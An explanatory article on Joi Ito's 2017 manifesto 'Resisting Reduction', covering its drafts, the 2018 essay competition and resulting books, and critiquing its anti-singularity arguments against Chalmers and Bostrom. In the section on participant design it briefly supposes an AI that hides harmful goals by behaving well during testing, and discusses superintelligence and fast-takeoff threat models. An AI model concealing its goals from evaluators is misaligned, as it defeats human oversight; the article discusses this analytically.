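# Joi Ito's "Resisting Reduction" and its case against the singularity

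## The essay and how it was published

"Resisting Reduction: A Manifesto" is a 2017 essay by Joichi (Joi) Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ito rejects the singularity, the predicted point at which artificial intelligence (AI) improves so fast that it surpasses humans and ordinary forecasting fails. He blames the prediction on reduction, which means treating a complex system as if a few measurable quantities captured all that matters in it, and he finds the same habit in companies that pursue growth without limit. Instead of machines that compete with people, he proposes "extended intelligence", which treats intelligence as a property of people and machines as a joint system. He also proposes "participant design", in which people design a system from within, as some of the people it affects. The aim of such design is flourishing, by which Ito means vigour and health rather than scale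 or power.

Ito came to the subject as an entrepreneur. Born in Kyoto in 1966, he founded internet companies in Japan, invested early in Flickr and Kickstarter, and chaired and later ran Creative Commons, which publishes licences that let authors share their work freely. He took over the Media Lab, founded by Nicholas Negroponte and Jerome Wiesner in 1985, in September 2011. He had no university degree at the time, but received a doctorate from Keio University in 2018. Under Ito, the lab got most of its money from membership fees paid by about 90 companies, although his essay likens the behaviour of profit-seeking corporations to cancer. The lab had also dropped sponsors who tried to dictate results.

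### The singularity, fast takeoff and Norbert Wiener

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than every human at intellectual work could design an even better machine, since designing machines is intellectual work, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for this idea in a 1983 magazine piece. In a 1993 essay he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used trends in computing to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024.

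In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave more attention to speed than to dates. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all tasks, and a fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, months or a few years. (Bostrom used "fast" only for minutes, hours or days.) Expecting superintelligence doesn't require expecting a fast takeoff or welcoming either one.

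Ito treats these positions as one. Version 1.0 of the essay names none of the four writers and argues against "Singularitarians" in general. He defines their belief as the view that AI will overtake humans through exponential growth and that everything people have done until now is insignificant. Good's argument, for one, depends only on the first claim, which is a forecast, and not on the second, which is a judgement of worth.

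In a footnote, Ito describes the singularity as the vertical line at which the exponential growth curve goes vertical, but an exponential curve never becomes vertical. If a quantity I grows in proportion to its own size, so that dI/dt = kI, then I = I₀eᵏᵗ, which is finite at every date. A true mathematical singularity requires faster feedback. For example, if dI/dt = kI², then I = 1/(k(T − t)), which grows without bound as t approaches the date T. Popular usage has always been looser. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" while describing the change as a single exponential with no decisive tipping point.

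In 2017 the literary agent John Brockman prompted the essay by inviting Ito to read and discuss Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) with a circle of thinkers, as part of a collaborative book project. Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, and his book explains its social consequences to general readers. Ito writes in his preface that he had long planned a manifesto against the singularity and that the invitation contributed to the thoughts in it.

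Ito took mainly moral ideas from Wiener. Wiener warned that an organisation which uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" gains nothing from their being flesh and blood. He called corporations "machines of flesh and blood" and automation "machines of metal", and Ito adds the large Silicon Valley companies as "machines of bits". Wiener also observed that a person can believe in progress as a fact without believing in it as an ethical principle, and Ito uses this distinction to argue against pursuing growth for its own sake. The two differ on method. In Ito's reading, Wiener's cybernetics mostly regulates systems from an outside, objective standpoint. Ito prefers second-order cybernetics, which studies feedback systems that include the observer.

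### Drafts, versions and open comment

A first draft appeared in October 2017. On 31 October, the technology and culture site Boing Boing reproduced three paragraphs of the draft's conclusion in a notice titled *Resisting Reduction Manifesto* (2017). The same three paragraphs appear in version 1.0, so most of the ending was already in the first draft.

The date of version 1.0 is less certain. The Media Lab's publication record for Ito (2017), *Resisting Reduction*, gives 14 November 2017 but no version number. Ito (2018), announcing the essay competition on his blog, also dates the essay to November, though the post twice calls it "Reducing Reduction". Boing Boing (2017) reported the "1.0" text only on 20 December and described it as a major advance on the October draft. Either Boing Boing was a month late, or the November text was an intermediate draft that Ito numbered afterwards, and the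 surviving dates fit both explanations.

The essay appeared in the *Journal of Design and Science* (JoDS), a joint venture of the Media Lab and the MIT Press. The journal runs on PubPub, an open-access platform where readers can comment on a text and authors can revise it. In his preface, Ito described three phases of publication. The essay would first go online for comment. A revised version would then appear with essay-length responses as an issue of the journal, and the MIT Press would later print a selection of the responses as a book. The credits list a review, research and editing team of four (Catherine Ahearn, Chia Evers, Natalie Saltiel and Andre Uhl) and no outside referees.

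A mailing list preserved a copy of the journal's page for Ito's *Resisting Reduction* with some of the comments still among the paragraphs, and at least one of them changed the text. Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist at Harvard, explained that a fitness landscape assigns a fitness value to every genotype, and suggested citing his own textbook. Ito copied the explanation almost word for word into a footnote. He left out Nowak's remark that in a game, where each player's success depends on what the others do, the landscape changes as the population moves over it, though this fits Ito's picture of parts adjusting to one another better than a fixed landscape does. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain also commented, as did the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who was full of praise and asked whom Ito wanted to read the manifesto and what he wanted to do with it.

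In version 1.2 of *Resisting Reduction*, Ito (2018) described the first two phases as complete. The page then showed 99 comments and eight footnotes, one footnote more than version 1.0. The opening paragraph, which contrasts nature's ecosystem with exponential financial growth as a model for AI, had not changed.

The responses made up the journal's third issue. MIT Media Lab's *JoDS Issue 3* announcement presents it as questioning the singularity together with market-based decision making, and names seven contributors:

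- Nicky Case, who makes interactive explanations of complex subjects
- Pip Mothersill, a designer
- John Palfrey, a legal scholar
- Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*
- Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America
- Anjali Sastry, who teaches management at MIT
- Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the Media Lab

Ito restated his case for a wider public in *Wired* magazine in 2019. He repeated the central passage on extended intelligence, a term he had been using since 2016, nearly unchanged. He added one small qualification, criticizing artificial intelligence "as defined by many", whereas in the manifesto he had criticized the formulation outright.

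### The 2018 competition

Ito and Amy Brand, director of the MIT Press, also conceived an open essay competition, which the journal announced in February 2018. Entrants first sent a proposal of at most 300 words, due on 2 March. The journal notified semi-finalists on 2 April, and they had until 1 June to write essays of 3,000 to 5,000 words. Proposals could come from any discipline but had to "engage with and expand the conversation" that the manifesto and the third issue had begun. In its *Resisting Reduction* competition notice, the MIT Media Lab promised up to ten awards of $10,000 and a print volume in spring 2019.

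The journal received more than 260 proposals and invited 50 of the applicants to write full essays (MIT, 2018). Ten won after a double-blind review, in which writers and reviewers do not know each other's names. According to MIT News' *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future*, the judges chose to award every available prize, and the Media Lab and an MIT Press fund for experimental publishing paid for them. This review was stricter than the one the manifesto itself had gone through. Still, Ito's own laboratory co-published the journal, and its board chose the winners from people who had agreed to continue the conversation he started. The number of entries is therefore evidence of interest in the theme but only weak evidence of agreement with his argument.

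The winning essays went online under a Creative Commons licence as issue 3.5 of the journal, the number given in MetaFilter's *AI, Indigenous Epistemologies and the Circle of Relationships* (2019). Few of the writers worked on AI systems for a living. The table lists all ten essays and the two later books in which they appeared or were due to appear.

| Winning essay | Author and occupation in 2018 | In the book listed for 2020 | In the book of 2021 |
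|---|---|---|---|
| The Wicked Queen's Smart Mirror | Snoweria Zhang, research fellow at MIT's Senseable City Lab | Yes | Yes |
| Making Kin with the Machines | Jason Edward Lewis, professor of computational media; Noelani Arista, historian of Hawaiʻi; Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, artists | Yes | Yes |
| Systems Seduction | Gary Zhexi Zhang, graduate student in art at MIT | Yes | Yes |
| Design Justice, AI, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination | Sasha Costanza-Chock, associate professor of civic media at MIT | Yes | Yes |
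| Systems Justice | Vafa Ghazavi, doctoral student at Oxford | Yes | Yes |
| Myth and the Making of AI | Kat Holmes, founder of an inclusive-design firm; Molly McCue, writer and musician | Yes | No |
| How to Become a Centaur | Nicky Case, maker of explanatory games | Yes | No |
| What Social Work Got Right and Why It Is Needed for Our [Technology] Evolution | Jaclyn Sawyer, data director at a charity for homeless people | Yes | Yes |
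| The Fluid Boundaries of Non-Communicable Disease | Cathryn Klusmeier, medical anthropologist and salmon fisherwoman | Yes | Yes |
| The Truth Will Set Us Free | Heidi Therese Dangelmaier, inventor and founder of the firm Girlapproved | No | No |

### Two books

The print volume missed its planned publication date of spring 2019. The bookseller Schweitzer lists Ito (2020), *Resisting Reduction*, as a 224-page paperback, edited by Ito and published on 4 February 2020, that contains the manifesto followed by nine responses. The nine responses match the list of contributors, which includes every winning essayist except Dangelmaier.

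Other booksellers' entries differ slightly. Eyrolles, a bookshop in Paris, dates Ito (2019), *Resisting Reduction*, to 23 September 2019 and marks it unavailable. Labyrinth Books gives the February date for Ito (2020), *Resisting Reduction*, but lists 212 pages and a price reduced from $17.95 to $10.98. It is unclear whether this edition ever reached readers, because booksellers often base such entries on data that publishers send out before printing, and a discount does not prove that a shop had copies.

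Ito had left MIT by then. He resigned as Media Lab director, professor and employee on 7 September 2019, according to a letter MIT's president wrote that day (Reif 2019, *Fact-finding and action on the Media Lab*). The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that *The New Yorker* had just described an attempt to conceal the lab's fundraising relationship with the financier Jeffrey Epstein, which was larger than the lab had admitted.

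On 5 October 2021 the MIT Press published a different book, *Against Reduction*, by Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues. It contains seven of the winning essays and an introduction by Kate Darling, a researcher on the ethics of robots. It omits Case's essay and the one by Holmes and McCue, both of which were due to appear in the earlier volume. The subtitle also changed, from "Designing Our Complex Future with Machines" to "Designing a Human Future with Machines".

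Ito is no longer the editor. The title page of *Against Reduction* (Arista and colleagues) lists the ten essayists alphabetically and names no editor, and the copyright page includes thanks to anonymous peer reviewers. The manifesto comes last, as an appendix beginning on page 141. A library record shows that the appendix opens with the same paragraph on nature's ecosystem that Ito had put online in 2017, now with "sixty" spelled out. The book's description in a directory of open-access books qualifies the manifesto's title, saying that "we need not always resist reduction" because simplifying helps people to interpret complicated situations.

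The book's licence also rules out commercial use and altered versions, whereas anyone may reuse or adapt the online manifesto with credit, even for profit. Neither Reif's letter nor the front matter of the 2021 book connects Ito's resignation with the change from one book to the other.

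## The argument from biology and systems theory

### Currencies and cancers

In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, the copy of version 1.0 on his blog, Ito starts from photosynthesis. Plants turn sunlight, water and carbon dioxide into glucose and oxygen, and other organisms turn those into further molecules. Scientists often call such molecules "currencies" because cells and processes exchange them to mutual benefit. Each currency works only in certain processes, and none can be exchanged for all the others. Whenever one organism produced a surplus of something, another evolved to live on it. Ito argues that this web of exchanges lets nature regulate itself, for example by keeping body temperature steady.

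Ito argues that human civilisation runs mainly on money and power, and that an institution that counts only money loses sight of its original purpose. He compares companies that pursue exponential financial growth to cancerous cells, which multiply regardless of their function. Healthy cells, by contrast, limit their growth in response to their surroundings and destroy themselves if they stray into the wrong organ.

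The biology is more complicated than this. All known cells use one molecule, adenosine triphosphate (ATP), for most work that needs energy, so life does have something like a common currency. Ito could answer that a cell can't store ATP for years or exchange it for the iron it lacks. Cancer is a harder problem for him, because it is natural too. In a comment on Ito's draft, Jonathan Zittrain wondered whether the growth paradigm might also come from natural processes, since some evolutionary biologists regard greed as an adaptation. Ito writes that evolution has given people yearnings to procreate and grow. Nature therefore offers models of both restraint and excess, and he needs a value judgement to prefer the ecosystem to the tumour. That judgement is easy to miss because Ito describes regulating growth and increasing diversity as things that evolution does. *Towards a culture of flourishing*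 (2020), a short academic summary of the manifesto, presents them as aims for designers instead.

Ito also calls the corporation "arguably an amortal super-intelligence". By "amortal" he means that it does not die of old age, though it can still go bankrupt. Corporations already have this kind of power, so he finds it naive to expect that more computing will solve the world's problems. But a company relies on people who think at human speed, and it can't copy its best engineer, so it is poor evidence about a machine without those limits. The comparison is a better reason to fear superintelligence than to dismiss it, because if an organisation made of people can pursue a narrow goal at people's expense, a more capable machine might do so too.

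### The charge of religion

Ito calls the singularity a new religion. He traces the belief to people who got rich when computers solved problems that others had thought impossible, and who now expect computers to keep succeeding at everything. Money and groupthink strengthen the belief, and there is very little negative feedback (a response that damps a process down) to correct it. Ito retreated slightly in *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future* (2019), where he called computation "seemingly knowable" instead of "knowable", as he had in 2017.

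A belief with a dubious origin can still be true. Ito has a point if the evidence is thin, because the confidence of people who would have believed in the singularity anyway adds nothing to the case for it. But some arguments for the singularity don't depend on Silicon Valley's confidence or on extrapolated trends. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rejected hardware trends as a guide because he thought software was the bottleneck. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half.

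David Chalmers's argument for the singularity has three premises, and a critic has to show which one fails. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that this AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, which he calls AI+. The third is that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, which is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention doesn't intervene.

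Ito writes that more computation makes people more computationally powerful but not more intelligent. He offers no argument for this, and whether it is true depends on what "intelligent" means. If the word includes wisdom about what to aim for, he is right almost by definition, but a machine could still outdo people at science or war. If it means performance on mental tasks, only experiments can show how much additional computation improves it.

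Chalmers also restates his argument without the word "intelligence". He assumes a capacity G such that a system with more G can build systems with proportionately more G, and a second capacity H, one that people care about, which rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have, both capacities explode unless something prevents it. This partly answers the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Ito's sentence still has some force, since Chalmers grants that intelligence may correlate more strongly with calculation than with wisdom and leaves open how strong such correlations are.

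### Exponentials and S-curves

Ito argues that growth along an S-curve looks exponential at first but then levels off at a ceiling. He writes that most people outside the "singularity bubble" believe in S-curves because nature adapts and regulates itself.

A small calculation shows how much follows from this. Let a quantity x start at 1 and double every period, so that x = 2ᵗ after t periods. An S-curve with the same start and the same initial rate of growth, but a ceiling K, obeys

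dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where r = ln 2,

and its solution is x = K / (1 + (K − 1)2⁻ᵗ). The bracket in the first equation is close to 1 while x is small and shrinks to zero as x nears the ceiling.

| Periods | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

After five periods the exponential and the lower S-curve differ by 3 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. A run of doublings therefore can't show that growth will be endless, and Ito can't infer a nearby ceiling just because growth always ends somewhere. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Practice of Change*, Ito (2018) adds a formula for the S-curve, S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Its ceiling is 1 only because of the units, and he does not say what level of machine ability the 1 would represent.

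An S-curve can also contain a fast takeoff. With a ceiling of 1,000, x grows about 31-fold between the fifth period and the fifteenth. If 31 were human level and each period lasted a month, machines would go from human level to about 31 times that in ten months, then level off as Ito expects. This would fit Chalmers's definition of the singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence, which he gives in *The Singularity*, a later reply to 26 commentaries. He accepts that physics limits intelligence but denies that human brains are near the limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had just reached it.

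The vertical line in Ito's footnote requires feedback that makes growth faster than steady doubling. If dx/dt = x² and x starts at 1, x reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Chalmers describes a mechanism with the same result, in which AI designers run on the computers they design. They take two years to double the computers' speed. Running twice as fast, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers says physical limits would interrupt the series, so the vertical line is an idealisation even here.

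Ito could have made his strongest objection to what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines improves on the last by 10 per cent, intelligence exceeds a hundred times its starting level after 49 improvements. If the gains instead keep halving, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He still finds the thesis plausible, because small differences in ability between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to create the computer, which an average person would not have done.

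### How far the analogy with nature reaches

A feature of living things carries over to AI only if its cause does too. Cells in a healthy body stop dividing because natural selection favoured bodies whose cells did so, and AI companies have no comparable history. But scarce resources limit both bacteria and data centres. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of energy or other resources, and that AI's self-improvement might too, although he expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+. Nature is good evidence that a limit exists, but where that limit lies depends on facts about computing that we can't learn from ecosystems.

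Reaching a ceiling can also be catastrophic. Ito concedes that a pandemic may cause "an extinction event, but growth will slow and things will adapt", so the adaptation he describes can include a species dying out. In the dissertation, he changed "things" to "humanity and society" and dropped a warning that the system might end up in a different state, without explaining his greater confidence. He had been more guarded when he answered the website Edge's 2015 question about machines that think. He was sure then that beauty, happiness and fun would persist but only guessed that human beings would have a role. In his defence, the manifesto is mainly directed at the belief that the singularity will save us, and levelling off after a disaster would not be salvation either. But someone could accept this whole argument and still fear superintelligence.

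Ito's prediction that growth will slow is also in tension with his view of the world as a set of systems that are "unknowable and largely inseparable from the observer". Similarly, the systems researcher Donella Meadows opens "Dancing With Systems" with a warning, excerpted in Sustainability Leaders Network's *Donella Meadows Publications*, that it is a terrible mistake to expect prediction and control from systems analysis. Ito's two positions are compatible if he means that broad limits can be known but details cannot, just as a firefighter can know that a fire will burn out without knowing which houses it will destroy. On that reading, though, he predicts only that growth will stop at some point, which could lie well beyond superintelligence. He also describes Silicon Valley as having little negative feedback, which gives little reason to expect an orderly slowdown.

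### Extended intelligence

Ito builds his alternative on second-order cybernetics. He argues that climate change, obesity and poverty often result from the tools people used on earlier problems, so more resources and control won't be enough to solve them. People who try to steer these systems are also part of them. He quotes the designer Kevin Slavin: "You're Not Stuck In Traffic--You Are Traffic." Ito applies the same idea to AI with the concept of extended intelligence.

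Ito had worked out the idea a year earlier with Slavin and others at the Media Lab. In *Extended Intelligence*, he borrows the journalist John Markoff's contrast between two laboratories of 1963. John McCarthy's group at Stanford hoped to build a thinking machine within a decade, while Douglas Engelbart's wanted computers to raise the intelligence of small teams of scientists and engineers. Ito suggests that intelligence has always lain in networks of minds and tools. The science writer Matt Ridley (2015) had made a similar case in *Among The Machines, Not Within The Machines*, using the example of a pencil, which takes thousands of people to make, none of whom knows how to make one.

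Ito's main example is chess. He wrote in 2016, citing a 2007 report, that teams of people and computers dominate both the strongest human players and the best chess computers. But such a team has an edge only as long as the person adds something the program lacks, so the example depends on how good chess programs are in a given year and can't show that intelligence must stay shared.

The theory has a similar weakness. Ito's essay credits "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that tools outside the skull can be part of a person's mind. In his later analysis of the singularity, Chalmers lists extended minds as one possible route to AI+, though he expects them to be at best a first stage because the biological brain would hold the system back. Extended intelligence could therefore be the start of an intelligence explosion, since a network in which machines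 do nearly all the thinking is still a network of people and machines.

Ito can reply that he is recommending a goal for designers, not making a forecast. According to MIT Media Lab's *A plea for AI that serves humanity*, he thought the term "AI" was tainted by the assumption that humans and machines must be opponents. Designers who adopt his term would judge a machine by its effect on the people around it, which is sensible however fast AI improves. In 2016 Ito also asked whether a collective intelligence might turn into a hive mind like the Borg of *Star Trek*, and thought that neither better machine learning nor a moratorium on research would prevent it.

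### Participant design and control

Ito's motto for participant design is "Humility over Control". He compares a good intervention to music, which can nudge a system in an unplanned direction while the system stays coherent. In an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, he put this more practically, calling for social advocates, lawyers, artists, philosophers and other citizens to help design extended intelligence from the start.

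These arguments don't address a machine that pursues harmful goals. Ito observes that machines with emergent intelligence have "discernibly different goals and methodologies" from people, but he doesn't ask what happens when the goals conflict. Chalmers does ask, and argues that a powerful system needn't be hostile to threaten people. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. He would therefore try to shape the values of AI systems before they become powerful, by programming them directly or by rewarding the right behaviour during training. Participation depends on each side having to take account of the other, and a far more capable machine might not have to take account of people.

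Ito came closest to an answer in a blog post written before the manifesto. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan had polled the public on what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma, and spoke of putting "society in the loop". Ito extended the idea to machines that decide on bail and parole. The public would help train such a machine and would test and audit its values, becoming its "ultimate creator and controller". So he did want control, as long as many people shared it. He also saw the obstacle that nobody can look inside a trained model and understand exactly what it would do. The public would have to judge the machine by its behaviour, and a machine with bad goals could behave well during testing.

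### Meadows's leverage points and the measure of flourishing

Ito draws on Meadows's essay "Leverage Points" for advice on how to change a system, and his dissertation reproduces its ranking of twelve places to intervene. The weakest is the system's numbers, such as taxes and standards. The next five are, in order, the sizes of its buffers, its physical layout, its delays, and the strength of its negative and positive feedback loops. Information flows rank sixth, rules fifth, and the power to change the system's structure fourth. The strongest three are the system's goals, the paradigm behind them and, at the top, the power to transcend paradigms.

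Ito illustrates Meadows's ranking with two stories that make it plausible but don't test it. The first is about Monopoly. Elizabeth Magie patented its ancestor, The Landlord's Game, in 1904 to teach children how rents enrich owners and ruin tenants. Ito writes that Parker Brothers kept the rules substantially the same and changed only the goal, which became to bankrupt everyone else. But the example doesn't cleanly separate goals from rules, since the condition for winning a game is one of its rules. The second story is about health workers in Cambodia who could not get people to take iron supplements, but did get them to cook with a lump of iron shaped like a lucky fish. People accepted the fish because of a local story, but any benefit to health came from the extra iron, and a dose is the kind of number that Meadows ranks last.

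Goals come third on Meadows's list, so anyone who shapes an AI system's goals is intervening at one of its strongest points. That is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's preference for humility over control. The ranking fits much better with Ito's hope that young people will bring about a turn away from greed through music and art. Chalmers thought that motivation was the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, because people or AI systems might decline to build the next, more capable system. A turn away from greed could have that effect. If it did, a human decision would have bent the curve, and people would have had to take the singularity seriously enough to decide against it.

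Ito argues that the new culture should aim for flourishing. He writes that "we can measure" how creatively a system adapts, how resilient it is and whether it uses resources "in an interesting way", but he gives no scale for any of these. A tumour would score well on all three, because it evolves resistance to drugs, survives attempts to destroy it and stimulates the growth of blood vessels that feed it. Ito would presumably apply the criteria to the whole patient rather than the tumour, but then someone has to decide whether the whole that counts is a company, a country or the biosphere.

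Ito asks for "a diverse array of measures" of flourishing rather than a single index, which would also be a reduction in his sense of the word. This leaves open what to do when resilience rises and creativity falls. In June 2018 the Media Lab and the standards body of the engineers' association IEEE announced a Council on Extended Intelligence, which planned a template for a wellbeing indicator that governments could use to redefine prosperity. Later that year Ito described the council as a new project "with no real output yet".

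## The winning essays and other readers' criticism

### A scanner with two settings

Ito's manifesto treats reduction mostly as a habit of companies and economies. In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Sasha Costanza-Chock (2018), one of the competition's winners, describes experiencing it at an airport. Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and transgender, was flying home from Detroit in June 2017 and had to step into a millimetre-wave scanner, a booth in which passengers raise their arms while a sensor circles them. An officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) selects "male" or "female" on a screen. The software then compares the passenger's shape with a statistical norm for that sex and marks in yellow any area that deviates too far. Costanza-Chock's chest sets off the alarm if the officer selects "male", and their groin does if the officer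 selects "female".

After an alarm, an officer searches the passenger by hand. The officer's sex is supposed to match the passenger's, so staff must again decide whether the passenger is male or female. That day a male officer said he would do the search, but a female officer stopped him, asked what Costanza-Chock preferred, and did it herself while a line of travellers watched.

More computing power would not have helped, because a more precise scanner would still compare the body with two norms that don't fit it. This supports Ito's remark that computational power and intelligence are different things. But software that looked for hidden objects without a sex setting could avoid this false alarm, and it too would reduce a body to measurements. The scanner example is therefore evidence against one bad simplification, and a better one might have fixed much of the problem.

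Costanza-Chock worries that AI systems will erase people on the margins, and thinks this is far more likely to happen through thousands of daily encounters than in a "spectacular moment of Singularity". This criticism holds whether or not the singularity arrives, so it is stronger than Ito's, because he ties the harm of reduction to a forecast he thinks is wrong.

Costanza-Chock shares Ito's worry that profit has become the test of a good AI system, but warns against blaming the ecological crisis on capitalism "alone". Capitalism interlocks with racism and sexism in what the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins calls the matrix of domination. The scanner is a good example, because a public agency operates it and profit alone doesn't explain its two settings. Costanza-Chock also describes the allocation of American visas as an algorithm that favoured white and wealthy applicants long before software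 existed. When the Department of Homeland Security dropped a plan to predict automatically who would be a good immigrant, it announced 180 jobs for people who would manually monitor the social media of immigrants from a list of about 100,000 names.

The essay's most technical point comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who in 1989 introduced "intersectionality", the idea that forms of discrimination combine in ways that are missed when each is examined separately. Black women at General Motors had lost a discrimination case because the company hired white women, and because the court saw too little evidence of discrimination against Black people in general. Costanza-Chock finds the same mistake in audits of AI that check one variable at a time. Suppose a system errs on 30 per cent of Black women and 10 per cent of everyone else, and an auditor tests equal numbers of Black women,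 Black men, white women and white men. Sorting the results by sex gives error rates of 20 per cent for women and 10 per cent for men, and sorting by race gives 20 per cent for Black people and 10 per cent for white people, so neither audit reveals the 30 per cent rate for Black women.

Joy Buolamwini of the Media Lab had to assemble a new set of face images before she could test computer vision on combinations of race and gender. She found that it worked best on white men and worst on Black women. In this case, a more detailed measurement corrected a crude one. Ito's argument allows for this, since he asked for many measures of success instead of one, but his attack on reduction gives little help in telling a good measure from a bad one.

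Costanza-Chock ends with the principles of the Design Justice Network, which 30 designers, artists and organisers first drafted in 2015, and says they "resonate closely" with participant design. The principles also include a rule that participant design lacks, about whose view should count most. They give priority to the people a design directly affects, and they make the designer a facilitator instead of an expert. Under Ito's definition, the officers, the manufacturer and every passenger take part in the airport system. Most passengers walk through the scanner without noticing the problem, so a vote among all the participants might well keep the two settings. Even under the network's principles, someone still has to decide between two groups that both claim to be harmed.

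### Kinship with machines

In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) ask why design should consider only people. They object to the manifesto's central idea that human flourishing comes first, which they call a "stubborn Enlightenment conceit". They find extended intelligence "doggedly narrow" and propose a wider "circle of relationships" that would include machines, from robot dogs to any future AI with a humanlike mind.

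Their clearest evidence is Ito's praise for the engineers' association IEEE, which was drafting guidelines for AI around human wellbeing. But they cut the quotation short. In the passage as Boing Boing reproduced it, Ito contrasts human wellbeing with "economic impact", so he was putting people ahead of money, not ahead of animals or machines. A few lines later he admires the Shinto priests of Ise, who have rebuilt their shrine every twenty years for 1,300 years to celebrate nature's cycles.

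The objection does apply to extended intelligence itself. A designer who follows Ito judges a machine by its effect on the people around it and doesn't consider what people might owe the machine. The Council on Extended Intelligence would face the same objection if its planned wellbeing indicator counted only humans.

Three of the four authors then write from their own traditions. Noelani Arista retells the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, a stillborn child from whose buried body the taro plant grew. The plant feeds his younger brother's descendants, so when they tend it, they care for a relative. Arista adds that people in Hawaiʻi have long used flourishing to judge whether conduct is right. Suzanne Kite draws on Lakota thought, in which stones can be ancestors that speak. Computers contain mined materials, so Kite concludes that anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the mines.

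Kite also argues that as long as a way of thinking allows people to enslave even one kind of thing, no other kind is safe. As a historical reason, the authors note that scientists and preachers once declared Indigenous people non-human. They also argue that treating anything human-like as a slave debases the master's other relationships. The main strength of this last argument is that it doesn't require machines to be conscious. It depends on habits carrying over from machines to people, though, which the essay supports with history rather than observations of people who use AI.

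The authors say they don't speak for their communities, and Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, describes the disagreement he met. Early in 2018 he and his wife gave a dinner for mostly Native friends from several nations, and he raised the idea of accepting AIs as kin. Most of the guests opposed it, some so strongly that he was surprised. Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, instead began with how to address an AI, saying a younger one would be *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. Asked whether he would accept an AI into his own circle, Goulet said "yes, but with a proviso", explaining that he would not treat a baby giraffe as he treats his baby grandchild. He also thought many Cree people would refuse outright.

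One guest later wrote to Pechawis that AI had so far developed as an "exploitative, capitalist technology", which was a reason for caution about making it kin. This is a serious difficulty for the proposal, because if a company owns the machine, a duty to the machine may in practice be a duty to the company. Pechawis accepts that the worry is valid but still thinks Cree understanding makes the machines relatives. He fears "hyper-intelligences" that work for governments and corporations and repeat, with greater power, the values behind genocide and environmental collapse, rather than a rogue machine that destroys humanity. His essay answers Ito, but it assumes, at least for the sake of argument, the kind of machine whose arrival Ito disputes.

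Pechawis suggests that Indigenous developers could create programming languages based on their own cultures. But he notes that Indigenous people make up 5 per cent of Canada's population and 2 per cent of the US population, so they would produce a tiny fraction of the world's AI. He would also offer to teach Indigenous languages to any self-aware AI that was curious. The four authors don't know whether such ideas can become general guidelines.

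### Systems thinking and politics

The artist Gary Zhexi Zhang begins his essay, *Systems Seduction*, sympathetically to Ito. He cites the manifesto's observation that cybernetics, once unpopular, has returned as a way to understand social and environmental problems, and he thinks it may help people towards a more hopeful future. But he also recalls *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned that the world system would collapse within a hundred years under "business as usual". Zhang sees its computer model as an early form of today's obsession with data and simulation. Its lead author was Donella Meadows, from whom Ito took his list of leverage points. The tradition that Ito sets against reduction thus also produced a simulation of the whole planet, which is itself a very large reduction.

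Zhang is more critical of decentralisation, the hope that spreading control across a network will also spread power. Velcro City's *The aesthetics of decentralisation*, a blog post recommending the essay, quotes his passage on blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly with no central owner. Zhang writes that blockchain has mostly enriched speculators, and that decentralising control "does not absolve us of the hard work of politics". He argues that people could build peer-to-peer services that benefit everyone, but someone would have to govern them, through nationalisation or other means. In his MIT thesis, *The aesthetics of decentralization*, Zhang (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about the decentralised web. He calls it a useful metaphor that helps people imagine alternatives, but a failure as a political project, because its builders make new social forms in software and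 leave the structures of technological capitalism unchallenged.

Zhang aims these arguments at blockchain and the decentralised web, but one can also ask his question of the manifesto: who would make a company give up growth? Ito expects a new culture to spread through music, fashion and spirituality, but a firm whose shareholders want growth can ignore all three. Ito could answer that laws seldom change before opinions do. Cultural change would then be a first step towards political change, which would still be the hard part.

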